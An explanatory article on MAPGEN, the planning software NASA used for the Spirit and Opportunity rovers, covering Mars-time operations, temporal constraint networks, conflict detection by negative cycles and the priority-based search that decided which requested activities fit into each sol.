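# MAPGEN and Its Successors: Planning Software and Human Planners in NASA's Mars Rover Operations

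## What did planning one day on Mars involve?

MAPGEN (Mixed-initiative Activity Plan GENerator) is planning software that NASA staff used from January 2004 to write the daily plans for Spirit and Opportunity, the two rovers of the Mars Exploration Rover (MER) mission. Each rover needed a new plan every sol, the Martian solar day of 24 hours, 39 minutes and 35 seconds. *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, by Bresina, Jónsson and two other developers of the software, reports that people on the ground had 19.5 hours to receive a rover's latest data, decide what it should do next and have the commands ready to send.

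### Two rovers on Martian time

Spirit landed in Gusev Crater on January 3, 2004. Opportunity landed three weeks later at Meridiani Planum, on the other side of the planet. Both were there to study the geology and look for signs of past water. Each six-wheeled rover ran on solar panels and a battery. Its mast carried cameras and an infrared spectrometer, and its arm carried a microscope camera, two more spectrometers and a rock grinder. According to Barrett, Bass and colleagues (2009) in *A Retrospective Snapshot of the Planning Processes in MER Operations*, the mission expected each rover to last 90 sols before dust on the panels left it without enough power. But gusts of wind kept clearing the dust, and both rovers were still working five years later.

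The team could not drive the rovers live because a signal took between 6 and 44 minutes to get to Mars and back. Instead, they sent instructions for a whole sol (a Martian day) at once and waited for the results. They also could not write instructions for many sols in advance, because a drive over dusty sand might stop short of its target and leave the rover unable to reach a rock it was meant to hold an instrument against. NASA Tech Briefs' *Mission Operations of the Mars Exploration Rovers* (2007) describes how the mission therefore divided its work into tactical and strategic planning. Tactical planning covered everything between the latest data and the commands for the next sol, and it ran on Mars time. Strategic planning, which included arranging communications and keeping a long-term science plan, could go more slowly.

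Each rover sent its data late in the Martian afternoon and shut down for the night. The tactical team worked through that night and sent new commands in the morning. Because a sol, or Martian day, is longer than an Earth day, the team started work about 39 minutes later every day. Bass, Wales and Shah (2004), in *Choosing Mars-Time*, describe the study behind this arrangement, which scored staffing schemes out of 1,000 points, with 400 for achieving the full mission return and 100 for morale. They call a solar-powered lander "a dying asset", and a single shift fixed to Earth time would have left some sols without new commands.

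About 250 people worked this way, and it tired them. One walked into a wall after a run of shifts, and another reported falling asleep at a freeway on-ramp. Bass and colleagues fairly point out that any job with long night shifts produces such stories. Still, these people had to find the mistakes in a complicated plan, sometimes in the middle of their own night.

### From data to commands

One shift received and analysed the data, and two more turned the findings into a plan and then into commands. Parke and Mishkin (2005), in *Best Practices in Shift Handover Communication*, report that the whole process took about 18 hours early in the mission. Bass and colleagues give 19 hours as the original figure. Either figure nearly fills the 19.5 hours available, though the Mars-time staffing plan reserved four hours of margin.

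Engineers first established what state the rover was in, and instrument specialists reviewed the data their instruments had returned. After an initial briefing, the scientists split into "theme groups" for subjects such as the atmosphere or the soil. *Distributed Operations for the Mars Exploration Rover Mission*, by Wick, Callas and colleagues, describes the groups working in parallel for several hours. Each group used a program called the Science Activity Planner to study the data, mark targets on the terrain and draft the observations it wanted.

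The Science Operations Working Group then met to decide what the rover would do on the next sol. On the day that Parke and Mishkin chart for Spirit, about 66 people attended the two-hour meeting. Smith (2012), in *Planning as an Iterative Process*, lists geologists, atmospheric scientists and biologists in the room, along with engineers who knew about driving, the arm, the power system or the radio links. They disagreed about where to go and what to measure. They ranked the proposals and argued over them, then arranged the accepted ones to fit the engineers' budgets for energy, time and bandwidth.

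Bresina and colleagues say that those budgets were only rough guides at this stage, and that the mission encouraged the scientists to ask for more than the rover could do. Planning researchers call this oversubscription. The purpose was to make sure that the final plan used all the rover's available resources. Too few requests would have wasted sunlight and battery charge, and any excess could be trimmed later.

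The Tactical Activity Planner, or TAP, was responsible for building and defending the activity plan, a timed list of what the rover would do. The TAP combined the scientists' requests with the engineers' own needs, such as testing how the heater on a particular motor behaved, and scheduled everything within the sol. The plan had to stay within energy and data limits and follow the flight rules, which are safety rules limiting what a spacecraft may do. A flight rule might forbid moving the arm while the rover is driving. The TAP used MAPGEN for this step.

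The TAP then took the finished plan to the activity plan approval meeting, one of the mission's safety gates. Scientists and mission specialists criticised the plan and, if all went well, accepted it, perhaps with small changes. The TAP had to be able to explain why each activity was where it was in the plan, and had to sign off on the plan as valid.

A rover could not execute an approved plan directly. Engineers used the plan to build command sequences, the low-level instructions that the onboard computer runs, and then checked and packaged them for transmission. The third shift, which had not attended the science meeting, did part of this work. Parke and Mishkin report that the second shift spent an hour face to face with the third, explaining the context and reviewing the validated plan. They consider this late handover both a risk, because little time remained to catch a misunderstanding,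 and a benefit, because people new to the plan reviewed it.

The TAP had only a small part of the 18 or 19 hours. On Parke and Mishkin's typical day, the science meeting ended at 21:00 and the second shift went home at 03:15. The shift had those six and a quarter hours to write the plan, hold the approval meeting and complete the hour-long handover. Barrett and colleagues say that activity planning for a single sol took up to 4 hours at first. By 2009 the team was preparing a rough "skeleton" of each sol in a spreadsheet beforehand, and often needed less than 45 minutes to plan as many as three sols. But the skeletons depended on months of experience with what a typical sol looked like, which nobody had in January 2004.

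### Why the plan was hard to write

A plan for one sol held from the high hundreds to the low thousands of low-level activities. The scientists requested far fewer observations than that, but each request expanded into component steps and required supporting activities. For example, the onboard computer had to be on, and a camera might need its heater running for 25 minutes before it could take a picture. If the TAP moved the picture, the heating had to move too.

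Energy was usually one of the tightest limits. The onboard computer alone drew enough power that the team used it sparingly. *My first day roving on Mars*, a trainee TAP's account of a first shift with Opportunity in 2013, describes a plan that was supposed to be easy. The rover would drive a couple of metres to a rock and take some pictures looking back at its tracks. But Opportunity had begun the sol at 80 percent charge, because of two long observations the sol before, and the team saw that even this short drive would run the battery dangerously low. They added a morning "nap" so that the panels could collect power, but needed several more rounds of changes to clear the required threshold by 0.1 amp-hour. Meanwhile, the people planning the drive had noticed a rock in the way that might hit the instrument arm, so they settled for driving up to it and stopping. The shift ran two hours over.

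That was more than nine years into the mission, when the team was experienced and the tools had improved. This is one person's account of a single day, but the trouble came from a battery depleted by the previous sol's science, a constraint the mission had faced from the start.

Data capacity was the other tight resource. In 2004 the rovers could transmit straight to Earth or relay through two orbiters, Mars Odyssey and Mars Global Surveyor. Malin Space Science Systems' *From Mars to Earth* explains that each orbiter passed over twice a day and that these passes carried most of the science data, while the direct link was meant for commands and the urgent data needed for planning. The amount that got through on each pass depended on the orbiter's path across the Martian sky and the direction the rover faced. The team knew the actual amount only after the data reached Earth. Any data that did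 not get through stayed in the rover's memory and took up space that the next sol's observations might need.

Many requests also had timing constraints. An ordinary photograph needs good light, whereas the infrared spectrometer works best when it is cold and dark. Atmospheric scientists might want several measurements of the sky's clarity, at least 30 minutes apart. Activities had to overlap because there were not enough daylight hours to run them one after another, but the flight rules prohibited some from running at the same time.

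The TAP also had to leave some requests out. Cutting from the bottom of a ranked list wouldn't work well, because the value of one observation often depends on another. Three different measurements of the same rock, for example, may be worth far more than three measurements of three rocks. Smith points out that, even by 2012, research on oversubscribed planning had mostly dealt with an easier case, in which each goal adds a fixed amount to a plan's score, each action subtracts from it, and the best plan has the highest score. A rover's battery doesn't fit that case, because using charge takes nothing away from the science until there is none to spare, and after that each added observation means dropping another.

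### Where MAPGEN came from

Planners on earlier missions worked by hand. They chose a time for each activity, and software simulated the result and reported any broken flight rules. The planners then worked out a repair and ran the simulation again. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California, which operated the rovers, had its own tool of this kind, a plan editor and resource simulator called APGEN, which several missions had used.

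In *MAPGEN*, Ai-Chang, Bresina and colleagues give the example of a picture that the camera must take between 10:10 and 10:30. A tool that only checks lets the user put the picture anywhere, then gives a warning if the time is wrong. With what they call active enforcement, the picture cannot leave the interval, so a user who drags it later finds that it stops at 10:30. This matters more with hundreds of linked activities, where each repair can break something else and the rounds of checking and fixing use up the night.

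Deep-space missions had traditionally taken weeks to turn new data into new commands, which made repairing plans by hand tolerable. The closest precedent for the rovers' schedule was Mars Pathfinder in 1997, which also worked on Mars time, with two shifts and 178 people in surface operations. MER had about 300 people, three shifts and two rovers to command every sol. Bresina and colleagues cite the time pressure, the complexity of the work and advances in planning technology as reasons for trying automated planning on MER.

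NASA's Ames Research Center, also in California, built MAPGEN jointly with JPL. According to a NASA release that SpaceNews carried in 2004, the work took three years and cost $3.25 million. Ames contributed EUROPA, an automated planning and scheduling system that can reason about constraints between activities. An earlier version had flown in 1999 as part of an experiment on the spacecraft Deep Space One. JPL contributed APGEN, its existing editor. Bresina and colleagues say that using APGEN as the front end was one of the requirements for getting the new technology into the mission. They don't say why, but presumably it was because the landing date was fixed and JPL already maintained APGEN and knew how to use it.

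The requirement made extra work for the developers, because APGEN stores each activity at one specific time and cannot represent the constraints between activities that EUROPA works with. They therefore kept two databases and wrote software to synchronise them. They also had to build a tool, the Constraint Editor, so that people could enter conditions such as "within 10 minutes of each other" for that day's observations.

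Kanna Rajan, who led the project at Ames, called MAPGEN the first AI-based system for operating a platform on another planet's surface. According to the same release, mission staff estimated that MAPGEN increased the science by 20 to 40 percent.

### Why the TAP stayed in charge of the plan

The "mixed-initiative" in MAPGEN's name means that a person and a program both add to and change the same plan. Their roles need not be equal, and in MAPGEN they weren't. The software enforced constraints continuously in the background, but it placed activities only when the TAP told it to, and it did not prompt the TAP for help while doing so. The TAP directed the work and judged whether the plan was any good.

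Bresina and colleagues rejected the idea of a program that would take in the goals and the state of the rover and return a finished plan, partly because of the approval meeting. There, the TAP had to defend the plan in front of the people whose observations were in it or had dropped out of it. In early user tests, plans built entirely by the software proved too difficult for a person to analyse in the time available, and TAPs preferred to build the plan in small pieces that they could follow. The developers give no figures for these tests, so it is hard to say how strong the effect was. Their account does fit what happened on the mission, where TAPs rarely used MAPGEN's command to plan everything at once.

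The developers' other reason was that they thought nobody could write down everything that makes a plan good in a form the software could use. Scientists had preferences about when to make observations, in what order, and which cuts would hurt least when something had to go. Other qualities depended on the plan as a whole. Two plans might contain the same observations and break no rules, yet one might let the battery run down in a way that made the engineers uneasy, or leave the next shift with much more complicated command sequences to write. An experienced person would see the difference, but a program would rank the plans as equal unless someone had thought to encode it. The range of preferences that Bresina and colleagues mention suggests that the missing knowledge was more than a short list of rules.

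Smith, who also worked at NASA Ames, later raised a problem that comes before either of these. A planning program needs goals to work from, and the scientists did not yet have them at the start of a science meeting. They had little idea of what was achievable, and they found out what they wanted by proposing options and looking at what each would rule out. Smith complained that the planning software came in too late, after the scientists had finished choosing, and that it could have helped them compare one possible sol with another. On the 2004 mission they made those comparisons with rough budgets and the Science Activity Planner, and the requests reached MAPGEN only after the meeting.

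## How does MAPGEN represent a plan and test it for conflicts?

Many of the scientists' requests reached the TAP with conditions about when they could happen and what had to come before or after them. MAPGEN stores the resulting plan twice. APGEN's copy, which the TAP sees on the screen, gives each activity one fixed time. EUROPA's copy gives each activity a range of possible times, along with the constraints that limit the range.

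### Two databases for one plan

APGEN can break an activity into its component steps, but only by a fixed recipe that does not depend on the rest of the plan. It then simulates the sol from beginning to end and calculates the state of each resource, which can be anything from an on-or-off condition to a complicated numerical quantity. Engineers fit the program to a new mission by writing what Bresina and colleagues call an "adaptation", which defines the types of activity, the resource calculations and the combinations of resource states that break a rule.

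EUROPA treats the times and settings of an activity as variables. Bresina and colleagues give the example of a heater for the panoramic camera that has to be on for 25 minutes from 8:00. With fixed values, one could write this as

`holds(8:00, 8:25, pan_cam_htr(on, 0:25))`

EUROPA instead stores

`holds(s, e, pan_cam_htr(state, dur))`

and keeps the values as separate constraints: s = 8:00, e = 8:25, state = on and dur = 0:25. Both versions carry the same information, but the second is much easier to loosen. If the heater may start at any time from 8:00 to 8:30, the constraint on s becomes a range, and the software can calculate the matching range for e.

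EUROPA also needs rules about which activities depend on which others. In *MAPGEN Planner*, Ai-Chang, Bresina and colleagues describe a rule that the camera must be on and warmed up before it takes a picture, and available throughout. When the TAP adds a picture to the plan, the software uses this rule to add the missing warm-up and a constraint tying it to the picture. Because the constraint stays in the database, moving the picture also moves the warm-up.

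A synchroniser keeps the two databases consistent when either one changes. If the TAP moves an activity on the screen, EUROPA recalculates the time ranges of everything connected to it. MAPGEN then picks one time from each range and displays the result.

On MER, EUROPA checked only the timing of a plan. *Explanations and Recommendations for Temporal Inconsistencies* (Bresina and Morris, 2006) reports that all the constraints in the MER application, and all the conflicts between them, were temporal. A plan could therefore pass EUROPA's test and still run the battery too low. The TAP needed APGEN's resource simulation to detect that problem.

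Users entered the scientists' own conditions through the Constraint Editor, a separate program where they could see the day's activities and add, change or delete the constraints between them. The developers could not build all these conditions into the software beforehand because each sol's observations might need a combination nobody had foreseen.

### Time as a network of differences

Dechter, Meiri and Pearl (1991), in *Temporal constraint networks*, set out the form in which EUROPA handles time, the simple temporal network. Its variables are time points, such as the start or end of an activity. Each constraint puts an upper limit on the difference between two of them:

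y − x ≤ b

In words, y comes at most b minutes after x. Because b can be negative, the same form can also express a minimum. For example, if y must come at least 30 minutes after x, then x − y ≤ −30. A condition with both a minimum and a maximum, such as "between 30 minutes and six hours later", becomes two inequalities.

To represent clock times, the network also includes a time point called the origin, which stands for time zero. "Start by 8:30" then becomes a limit on the time between the origin and the activity's start. The origin can be any convenient moment. In a MER case that Bresina and Morris reproduce, the origin is about 181 million seconds, or more than five and a half years, before the plan begins.

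A solution gives every time point a value such that all the inequalities hold. The network is consistent if it has at least one solution.

"Simple" here means that the permitted difference between any two points is a single unbroken range, so the network cannot express "before lunch or after lunch". Dechter and colleagues show that this restriction makes consistency easier to check. With single ranges, a short, well-known calculation determines whether the network is consistent. If a constraint may offer even two separate ranges, the problem becomes NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every large case.

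### The camera and its heater

Suppose that a camera's heater must start between 8:00 and 8:30 and run for 30 minutes. The camera must start between 9:20 and 9:40, and at most 5 minutes after the heating ends. No timetable can meet all these conditions, and drawing them as a network shows why.

Let O be the origin, set at 8:00. H is the start of the heating, E is its end and C is the start of the camera activity. In minutes, the constraints are:

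| Condition | Inequality |
|---|---|
| Heater starts at 8:00 or later | O − H ≤ 0 |
| Heater starts by 8:30 | H − O ≤ 30 |
| Heater runs for at least 30 minutes | H − E ≤ −30 |
| Heater runs for at most 30 minutes | E − H ≤ 30 |
| Camera starts no earlier than the end of heating | E − C ≤ 0 |
| Camera starts at most 5 minutes after heating | C − E ≤ 5 |
| Camera starts at 9:20 or later | O − C ≤ −80 |
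| Camera starts by 9:40 | C − O ≤ 100 |

The software can find the conflict by propagation, among other ways. It takes a constraint, narrows the ranges of the two time points that the constraint connects, and passes any change on to the neighbouring constraints until nothing changes or some range is empty. Here the heater must start by 8:30, so the heating must end by 9:00, which means the camera must start by 9:05. But the camera may not start before 9:20, so the range for its start time is empty.

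The conflict appears as a loop if one draws the network as a graph. Each time point is a dot, and each inequality y − x ≤ b is an arrow from x to y labeled b. Adding up the labels along a path from one point to another gives an upper limit on the second point's time minus the first's. Here the path from O to H (30), E (30), C (5) and back to O (−80) adds up to −15.

A round trip with a negative total is a negative cycle, and it always means a conflict. The reason becomes clear on adding up the four inequalities:

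(H − O) + (E − H) + (C − E) + (O − C) ≤ 30 + 30 + 5 − 80

Each time point on the left appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the left side is always zero. The right side is −15. Since zero is greater than −15, no choice of times can satisfy the inequality.

The four constraints in the cycle form a nogood, a set of constraints that cannot all hold together. The other four in the table are not involved. The nogood is minimal, because dropping any one of its constraints would remove the conflict. The total shows that the constraints must be loosened by 15 minutes. The heater could start 15 minutes later or run 15 minutes longer, or the camera could wait an extra 15 minutes after the heating or start 15 minutes earlier. The arithmetic gives no reason to prefer one of these changes, but an engineer might know that the camera cools too quickly to wait, and a scientist might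 know that the light is wrong before 9:20.

### Why checking for negative cycles is enough

So far this shows only that a network with a negative cycle has no solution. For the test to be useful, every network without a negative cycle must also have a solution. Dechter and colleagues prove both directions and credit the theorem to earlier work by several computer scientists.

The proof of the reverse direction also produces a timetable. The numbers on the arrows serve as distances, some of them negative. If no cycle is negative, going around a cycle never shortens a route, so each time point has a definite shortest distance from the origin. That distance becomes the point's time. For any arrow from x to y with the number b, one route to y goes to x first and then follows the arrow, so the shortest distance to y is at most the shortest distance to x plus b. This is the constraint y − x ≤ b.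 The same argument applies to every arrow, so the timetable satisfies all the constraints.

Testing a plan for conflicts therefore means finding shortest distances, and Bresina and colleagues name the Bellman-Ford algorithm as the method. The algorithm first labels the origin 0 and every other point infinity. It then goes through all the arrows. If the label at an arrow's tail plus the arrow's number is less than the label at its head, the algorithm lowers the head's label to that sum. It repeats this pass through the arrows until no label changes.

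In the heater example, H gets the label 30, E gets 60 and C gets 65. The arrow from C back to the origin then lowers the origin's label from 0 to −15, which would mean that 8:00 has to come no later than 7:45. Another trip round the cycle would move that limit to 7:30, and the labels would keep falling for as long as the program ran.

In a network with n points and no negative cycle, a shortest route never needs more than n − 1 arrows, so all the labels settle within n − 1 sweeps. If one more sweep still lowers a label, there is a negative cycle, and the program can find it by tracing back which arrow last lowered each label. For a network of 2,000 points and 10,000 constraints, the whole test takes at most about 20 million additions and comparisons, which was a small job even for a computer in 2004. MAPGEN had to repeat the test whenever the TAP changed something.

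The Constraint Editor ran this kind of check on the scientists' constraints before planning began. It showed the user the first nogood the algorithm found and, after the user had fixed it, the next one, if any. Bresina and Morris explain that these nogoods were simple enough to display as they were. The editor dealt only with whole observations and the scientists' own constraints, without the component steps or the orderings that the software adds later. During planning, a nogood could contain hundreds of constraints, and the TAPs did not use these nogoods.

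### What a flexible plan contains

Suppose the heater is now allowed to start as late as 9:10. The first number in the cycle rises from 30 to 70, the total becomes +25, and the network is consistent. The software can then calculate which starting times are possible.

The latest start is the shortest distance from O to H, which is 70 minutes, or 9:10. The earliest start is the shortest distance from H back to O, with its sign changed. The direct arrow gives 0, which would allow a start at 8:00, but the route through E and C is shorter, at 30 + 5 − 80 = −45, so the earliest start is 8:45. This is because the camera can't start until 9:20, so the heating can't end before 9:15 and therefore can't start before 8:45.

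Allowing the heater to start after 9:10 would not help either, because the heating would then end after 9:40, the latest time the camera can start.

The heater's feasible range is therefore 8:45 to 9:10, and the camera's is 9:20 to 9:40. Dechter and colleagues prove that these ranges are exact, meaning that each time in them belongs to at least one complete solution. But not every combination of times works. If the heater starts at 8:45 and the camera at 9:40, both times are in range, but the gap between the end of heating and the start of the camera is 25 minutes, which is too long. A flexible plan therefore has to keep the constraints as well as the ranges, and it represents a set of valid timetables.

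All this depends on the network being consistent. An inconsistent network has no solution, so its time ranges are meaningless, and Bresina and colleagues say that EUROPA could not propagate information through a plan with violated constraints. MAPGEN therefore always kept EUROPA's copy of the plan consistent. If a user's edit violated a constraint, the software adjusted the plan to remove the violation.

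### Three kinds of constraint

Some constraints came from the mission's engineers long before landing, some came from that day's scientists, and MAPGEN added others itself. They all look alike in the network, but a TAP resolving a conflict needs to know where each one came from, because only some can be changed.

Model constraints apply on every sol. They include the definitions of activities, such as the steps in a spectrometer measurement and their order. They also include flight rules against overlap, such as the bans on driving while the arm moves and on two activities pointing the mast at once.

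Daily constraints apply to particular activities in one sol's plan. Most came from the scientists, who might want a measurement within certain hours because of the light or temperature, or one observation immediately after another. A picture documenting where the arm has touched a rock has to be taken after a two-minute wait for vibrations to die down, and before the arm moves again. TAPs could also add daily constraints by pinning an activity to a fixed time. They usually did this for communication sessions, but sometimes also pinned science activities while making their final adjustments.

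Expedient constraints are orderings that MAPGEN adds to keep two activities from overlapping. It needs them because a simple temporal network can't represent a flight rule against overlap. "No driving while the arm moves" allows the drive to finish before the arm starts or the arm to finish before the drive starts, which is a choice between two separate ranges. MAPGEN picks one order, say the arm first, and adds only that to the network as an ordinary inequality. The test for negative cycles then works as before.

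This keeps each test fast, but the software may have many combinations to test. Twenty pairs of activities that must not overlap can be ordered in more than a million ways, and a conflict under one set of choices does not show whether the others also conflict. Suppose a new activity needs 40 minutes and the plan has two free gaps of 30 minutes each. Until the software decides where the new activity goes, the network may contain no negative cycle, because the total free time is sufficient. The software finds the conflict only by trying each gap in turn, and each attempt produces a different nogood.

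Bresina and Morris describe a conflict from the mission that involved all three kinds of constraint. They translated it into a simplified version of the MER rules to study it. The plan already contained a long measurement with the arm's X-ray spectrometer, followed by one with its Mössbauer spectrometer, which identifies minerals that contain iron. It also contained a radio session with an orbiter at a fixed time. The TAP wanted to add another X-ray measurement, which the scientists had asked to schedule before the other two measurements.

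The new measurement needed about 8 hours and 39 minutes, most of it for collecting data. The existing X-ray measurement needed another 8 hours and 11 minutes. Moving the arm, switching on the Mössbauer spectrometer, and leaving a gap before the radio session then took about 11 minutes more. Together, these steps required 17 hours between the start of the plan and the session, but just under 12 hours and 28 minutes were available, so the plan was more than four and a half hours short.

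The spectrometer had to be switched on before the radio session only because MAPGEN had put them in that order. The two could not overlap, but either could go first. When Bresina and Morris had the software remove the Mössbauer measurement, insert the new X-ray measurement and then plan the Mössbauer again, it went in after the radio session and everything fitted, without any scientist having to give anything up.

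A TAP would have had trouble seeing this during a shift. The scientists' constraints and the pins were familiar, at least in principle, but MAPGEN's display did not show the expedient constraints, including the one link in the chain that nobody wanted.

### Choosing the times to display

A flexible plan allows many timetables, and MAPGEN has to display one of them. It does this with the help of a reference schedule, which lists a preferred time for every time point. The preferred times don't have to be compatible with each other. Bresina and Morris give the procedure, which goes through the time points one by one:

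1. Look up the point's preferred time in the reference schedule.
2. If that time lies within the point's current range, use it. If it is too early, use the earliest time in the range. If it is too late, use the latest.
3. Fix the point at the chosen time, and propagate the effect to the ranges of all the other points before going on to the next.

Suppose a plan contains two activities, T1 and T2. T1 lasts 15 minutes, and T2 must not start until T1 has finished. The reference schedule lists preferred start times of 20 for T1 and 30 for T2, which conflict because T1 would run from 20 to 35. The procedure first places T1 at 20, which is allowed. Propagation then raises the earliest start of T2 to 35, so the procedure places T2 there, as close as possible to its preferred time.

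The procedure needs the propagation in step 3 because it could otherwise give the heater and the camera times that are each possible alone but not possible together. Propagation also means that the procedure never has to change an earlier choice. Dechter and colleagues prove that in a consistent network, any set of times that respects the shortest-distance limits between the points already fixed can be extended to the remaining points, in any order.

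The result is always valid, but it isn't always the smallest possible change. Suppose the example had a third activity, T3, which also prefers to start at 30, must also follow T1, and may overlap T2. If the procedure places T1 first, T2 and T3 each move by 5 minutes, for a total of 10. If T1 is free to start earlier, moving it alone from 20 to 15 would reduce the total to 5. The procedure doesn't find this solution because it fixes each point before considering the next. In *Strategies for Global Optimization of Temporal Preferences*, Morris, Morris and colleagues study the harder problem of finding the best times for a plan as a whole, which requires first defining "best" when activities have competing preferences.

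MAPGEN starts with no earlier plan to stay close to, so it creates its first reference schedule by solving an easier version of the problem that includes the scientists' constraints but leaves out the flight rules. It then uses the same procedure to choose times near each activity's nominal start, a default time that Bresina and Morris describe as somewhat arbitrary. After that, the reference schedule is the plan last shown on the screen.

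### Why small changes were easy to follow

Updating the reference schedule in this way keeps each new plan as similar as possible to the previous one. Bresina and colleagues say that respecting the existing plan is the key to making the automation feel natural and unobtrusive. They don't report an experiment comparing this approach with another, but it is easy to see what could go wrong without it.

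If MAPGEN always displayed the earliest possible times instead, the plan would still be valid, since Dechter and colleagues prove that the earliest times of all the points together form a solution. But if a TAP had put the heater at 9:00 and the camera at 9:32 because someone on the science team preferred the light then, the next recalculation, even for an unrelated activity, would move them back to 8:45 and 9:20. The TAP would have to check the whole plan after every edit to see what else had moved, and work out whether each change had a reason.

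With the reference schedule, the heater and the camera stay at 9:00 and 9:32 until a constraint forces them to move. If the TAP drags the camera to 9:40, the heating has to end between 9:35 and 9:40, and therefore start between 9:05 and 9:10. MAPGEN moves the heater to 9:05, the closest allowed time to its original start. Other activities also stay where they were if they can. A person can check a change this small in a few seconds and explain it later at the approval meeting.

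The software also used the reference schedule when it had to order two activities that could not overlap, and favoured the order that kept both near their previous times. The developers hoped users would take advantage of this by sketching a rough plan in the hopper, MAPGEN's holding area for activities not yet in the plan, and having the software turn the sketch into a valid plan.

A weakness of the method is that the reference schedule records times without the reasons for them. A start time that a TAP chose carefully with a scientist counts as much as a default that nobody has looked at. The schedule also preserves the side effects of earlier edits. In the example with T1 and T2, T2 moved from 30 to 35 to make way for T1. If the TAP then removes T1, T2 could return to 30, but the reference schedule now lists 35 as its preferred time, so T2 stays there until the TAP notices and moves it.

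## How does MAPGEN decide what fits into the day?

MAPGEN decides whether each requested activity goes into the plan and, wherever two activities may not overlap, which one goes first. The search makes both decisions together, because an activity can stay in the plan only if some ordering leaves room for it. MAPGEN must make these decisions before it can choose times to display.

### Searching by priority

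The scientists gave their requests priorities, and MAPGEN takes the most important ones first. For each activity, the search goes through these steps:

1. Start enforcing the activity's constraints, and add its component steps and any supporting activities, such as heating.
2. Find two activities that may not overlap and have no order yet. Put one before the other, preferring the order that is closer to the reference schedule.
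3. Test the network for a conflict. If there is none, go back to step 2 until every such pair has an order.
4. If there is a conflict, backtrack, which means undoing an earlier decision and trying the alternative. Charge the backtrack to a top-level activity, meaning a whole observation that somebody requested.
5. If an activity's charges exceed its allowance, take it out along with everything added for it, put it in the hopper and carry on with the rest.

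Planning researchers call the last step goal rejection. Bresina and colleagues say that an activity's priority determines its allowance, so more search effort can go into fitting in an important observation than a minor one.

The allowance applies to the whole observation because conflicts often appear between its parts. A panorama contains many steps, and the one that causes a conflict may be heating or a mast movement. If each step had its own allowance, one difficult observation could use up dozens of them. Rejecting only the failed step could leave a camera in the plan without its heating.

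As an invented example, suppose the scientists make three requests for the two hours between 10:00 and 12:00. All three require pointing the mast, so no two can overlap.

| Request | Priority | Duration | Backtracks allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panorama | 1 | 60 minutes | 6 |
| Infrared reading | 2 | 45 minutes | 4 |
| Sky pictures | 3 | 30 minutes | 2 |

MAPGEN adds the panorama first, when there is nothing for it to conflict with. It then schedules the infrared reading after the panorama, which brings the total to 105 minutes and leaves 15 to spare. The network is still consistent when MAPGEN adds the sky pictures, because nothing in it yet prevents them from overlapping the other two.

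MAPGEN tries the sky pictures before the panorama. The three activities now have to run one after another, which takes 135 minutes, so the test finds a conflict and the search backtracks once. MAPGEN then puts the sky pictures after the panorama, which passes because they could still overlap the infrared reading. Putting them before the infrared reading brings the total back to 135 minutes and causes a second backtrack, and putting them after it causes a third, exceeding the limit of two. MAPGEN moves the sky pictures to the hopper and keeps the panorama and the infrared reading in the plan.

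The search never tried putting the infrared reading before the panorama. That made no difference here, because the three activities take 135 minutes in any order. But it would matter if the panorama took only 45 minutes, making the total exactly 120. The infrared reading must finish by 11:45, before the ground gets too warm, and the sky pictures must start by 11:15. With the panorama before the infrared reading, all three positions for the sky pictures would still fail, and MAPGEN would reject the sky pictures as before. Yet all three activities would fit if the rover took the sky pictures at 10:00, the infrared reading at 10:30 and the panorama at 11:15. With a larger allowance, the search would have gone back, changed its first ordering and found this plan.

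An activity in the hopper may still fit into the day, because MAPGEN rejects an activity once it has used up its allowance, without proving that there is no room for it.

### Why the search stops early

MAPGEN's search is an incomplete version of a method that Matthew Ginsberg introduced in *Dynamic Backtracking* in 1993. When a search reaches a conflict, the simplest kind of backtracking undoes the most recent decision, even if that decision didn't contribute to the conflict. Ginsberg's method records why it ruled out each option, so it can undo a decision that did contribute and keep the unrelated decisions made since.

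The method discards a record when the reason behind it no longer applies. This saves memory, but it could in principle make the search repeat itself forever. Ginsberg proves that it doesn't, because each new record rules out possibilities that the search had not already ruled out. The method is therefore complete, meaning that it must eventually find a solution or establish that none exists.

The guarantee was a poor match for MER. Often no plan could include all the requested activities, and a complete search would have to prove this before dropping any of them. With 30 pairs of activities to order and a thousandth of a second for each test, trying every combination would take more than 12 days. Dynamic backtracking can rule out many combinations at once and would usually need far less time, but nobody could tell a TAP in advance how much less.

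According to Ai-Chang and colleagues, MAPGEN drops a low-priority activity when the search appears to be thrashing, or backtracking repeatedly without progress. They acknowledge that this gives up completeness. *Mission Operations Planning with Preferences* (Bresina, Khatib and McGann, 2006) lists responsiveness to the user among MAPGEN's important requirements. A good plan now would be more useful to a TAP with a few hours to finish the plan than a slightly better one at an unknown time. The scheduler designed for Perseverance doesn't backtrack at all. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (2020) explains that once the scheduler has placed an activity, it never moves or removes it during that run.

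Allowances limit the effort spent on each activity, but many difficult activities together can still take too long, so MAPGEN also has a timeout for the whole search. When time runs out, some of an activity's steps may be in order while others are still undecided. MAPGEN removes such half-planned activities and their supporting steps. The TAP gets back a smaller plan in which every activity is complete, and can try the removed ones again later.

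Bresina and colleagues report that the command to plan everything produced near-optimal plans, judged by the number of science observations in them, but they give no figures. Counting observations gives a two-minute picture the same weight as an eight-hour spectrometer measurement, so it is a poor guide to how much the scientists would have liked the plans.

Working by priority also has a drawback that larger allowances would not remove. Suppose a top-priority panorama needs 100 of the 120 free minutes, and two observations with the next priority need 60 minutes each. MAPGEN plans the panorama and rejects the other two, even if the scientists would have preferred the pair. The priorities rank individual requests but don't record what a combination is worth, so the TAP or the scientists had to notice such cases.

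### The foresight problem

Searching one activity at a time can cause trouble even when there is plenty of room. Suppose the scientists want a 10-minute picture of a rock (A), then two hours of grinding (C), then a 10-minute picture of the ground surface (B). If the pictures have a higher priority than the grinding, the search reaches them first. They use the same camera and can't overlap, so MAPGEN has to put them in order.

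At this point, the network allows B to go before A. Their order matters only because of the grinding, and MAPGEN doesn't enforce the grinding's constraints until it tries to insert the grinding into the plan. Then A must come before C and C before B, but the plan already has B before A. The loop through the three start times adds up to −140 minutes, so the network is inconsistent before the search considers a time for the grinding.

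Bresina and colleagues say that such clashes were common when MAPGEN added an activity to an existing plan. The earlier orderings suited the activities they were made for but often contradicted the new activity's constraints. The search can recover by backtracking and reversing the order of the pictures. In a full plan, though, the ordering at fault may be one of many, and the search may use up its allowed backtracks before reaching it. The grinding then ends up in the hopper even though the day has hours to spare.

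MAPGEN reduces the problem by including all the requests in its first reference schedule. In the example, it might put A at 10:00, the grinding at 10:10 and B at 12:10. When the search later has to order the two pictures, it tries A first because A's preferred time is earlier, so the grinding influences the plan before it is added.

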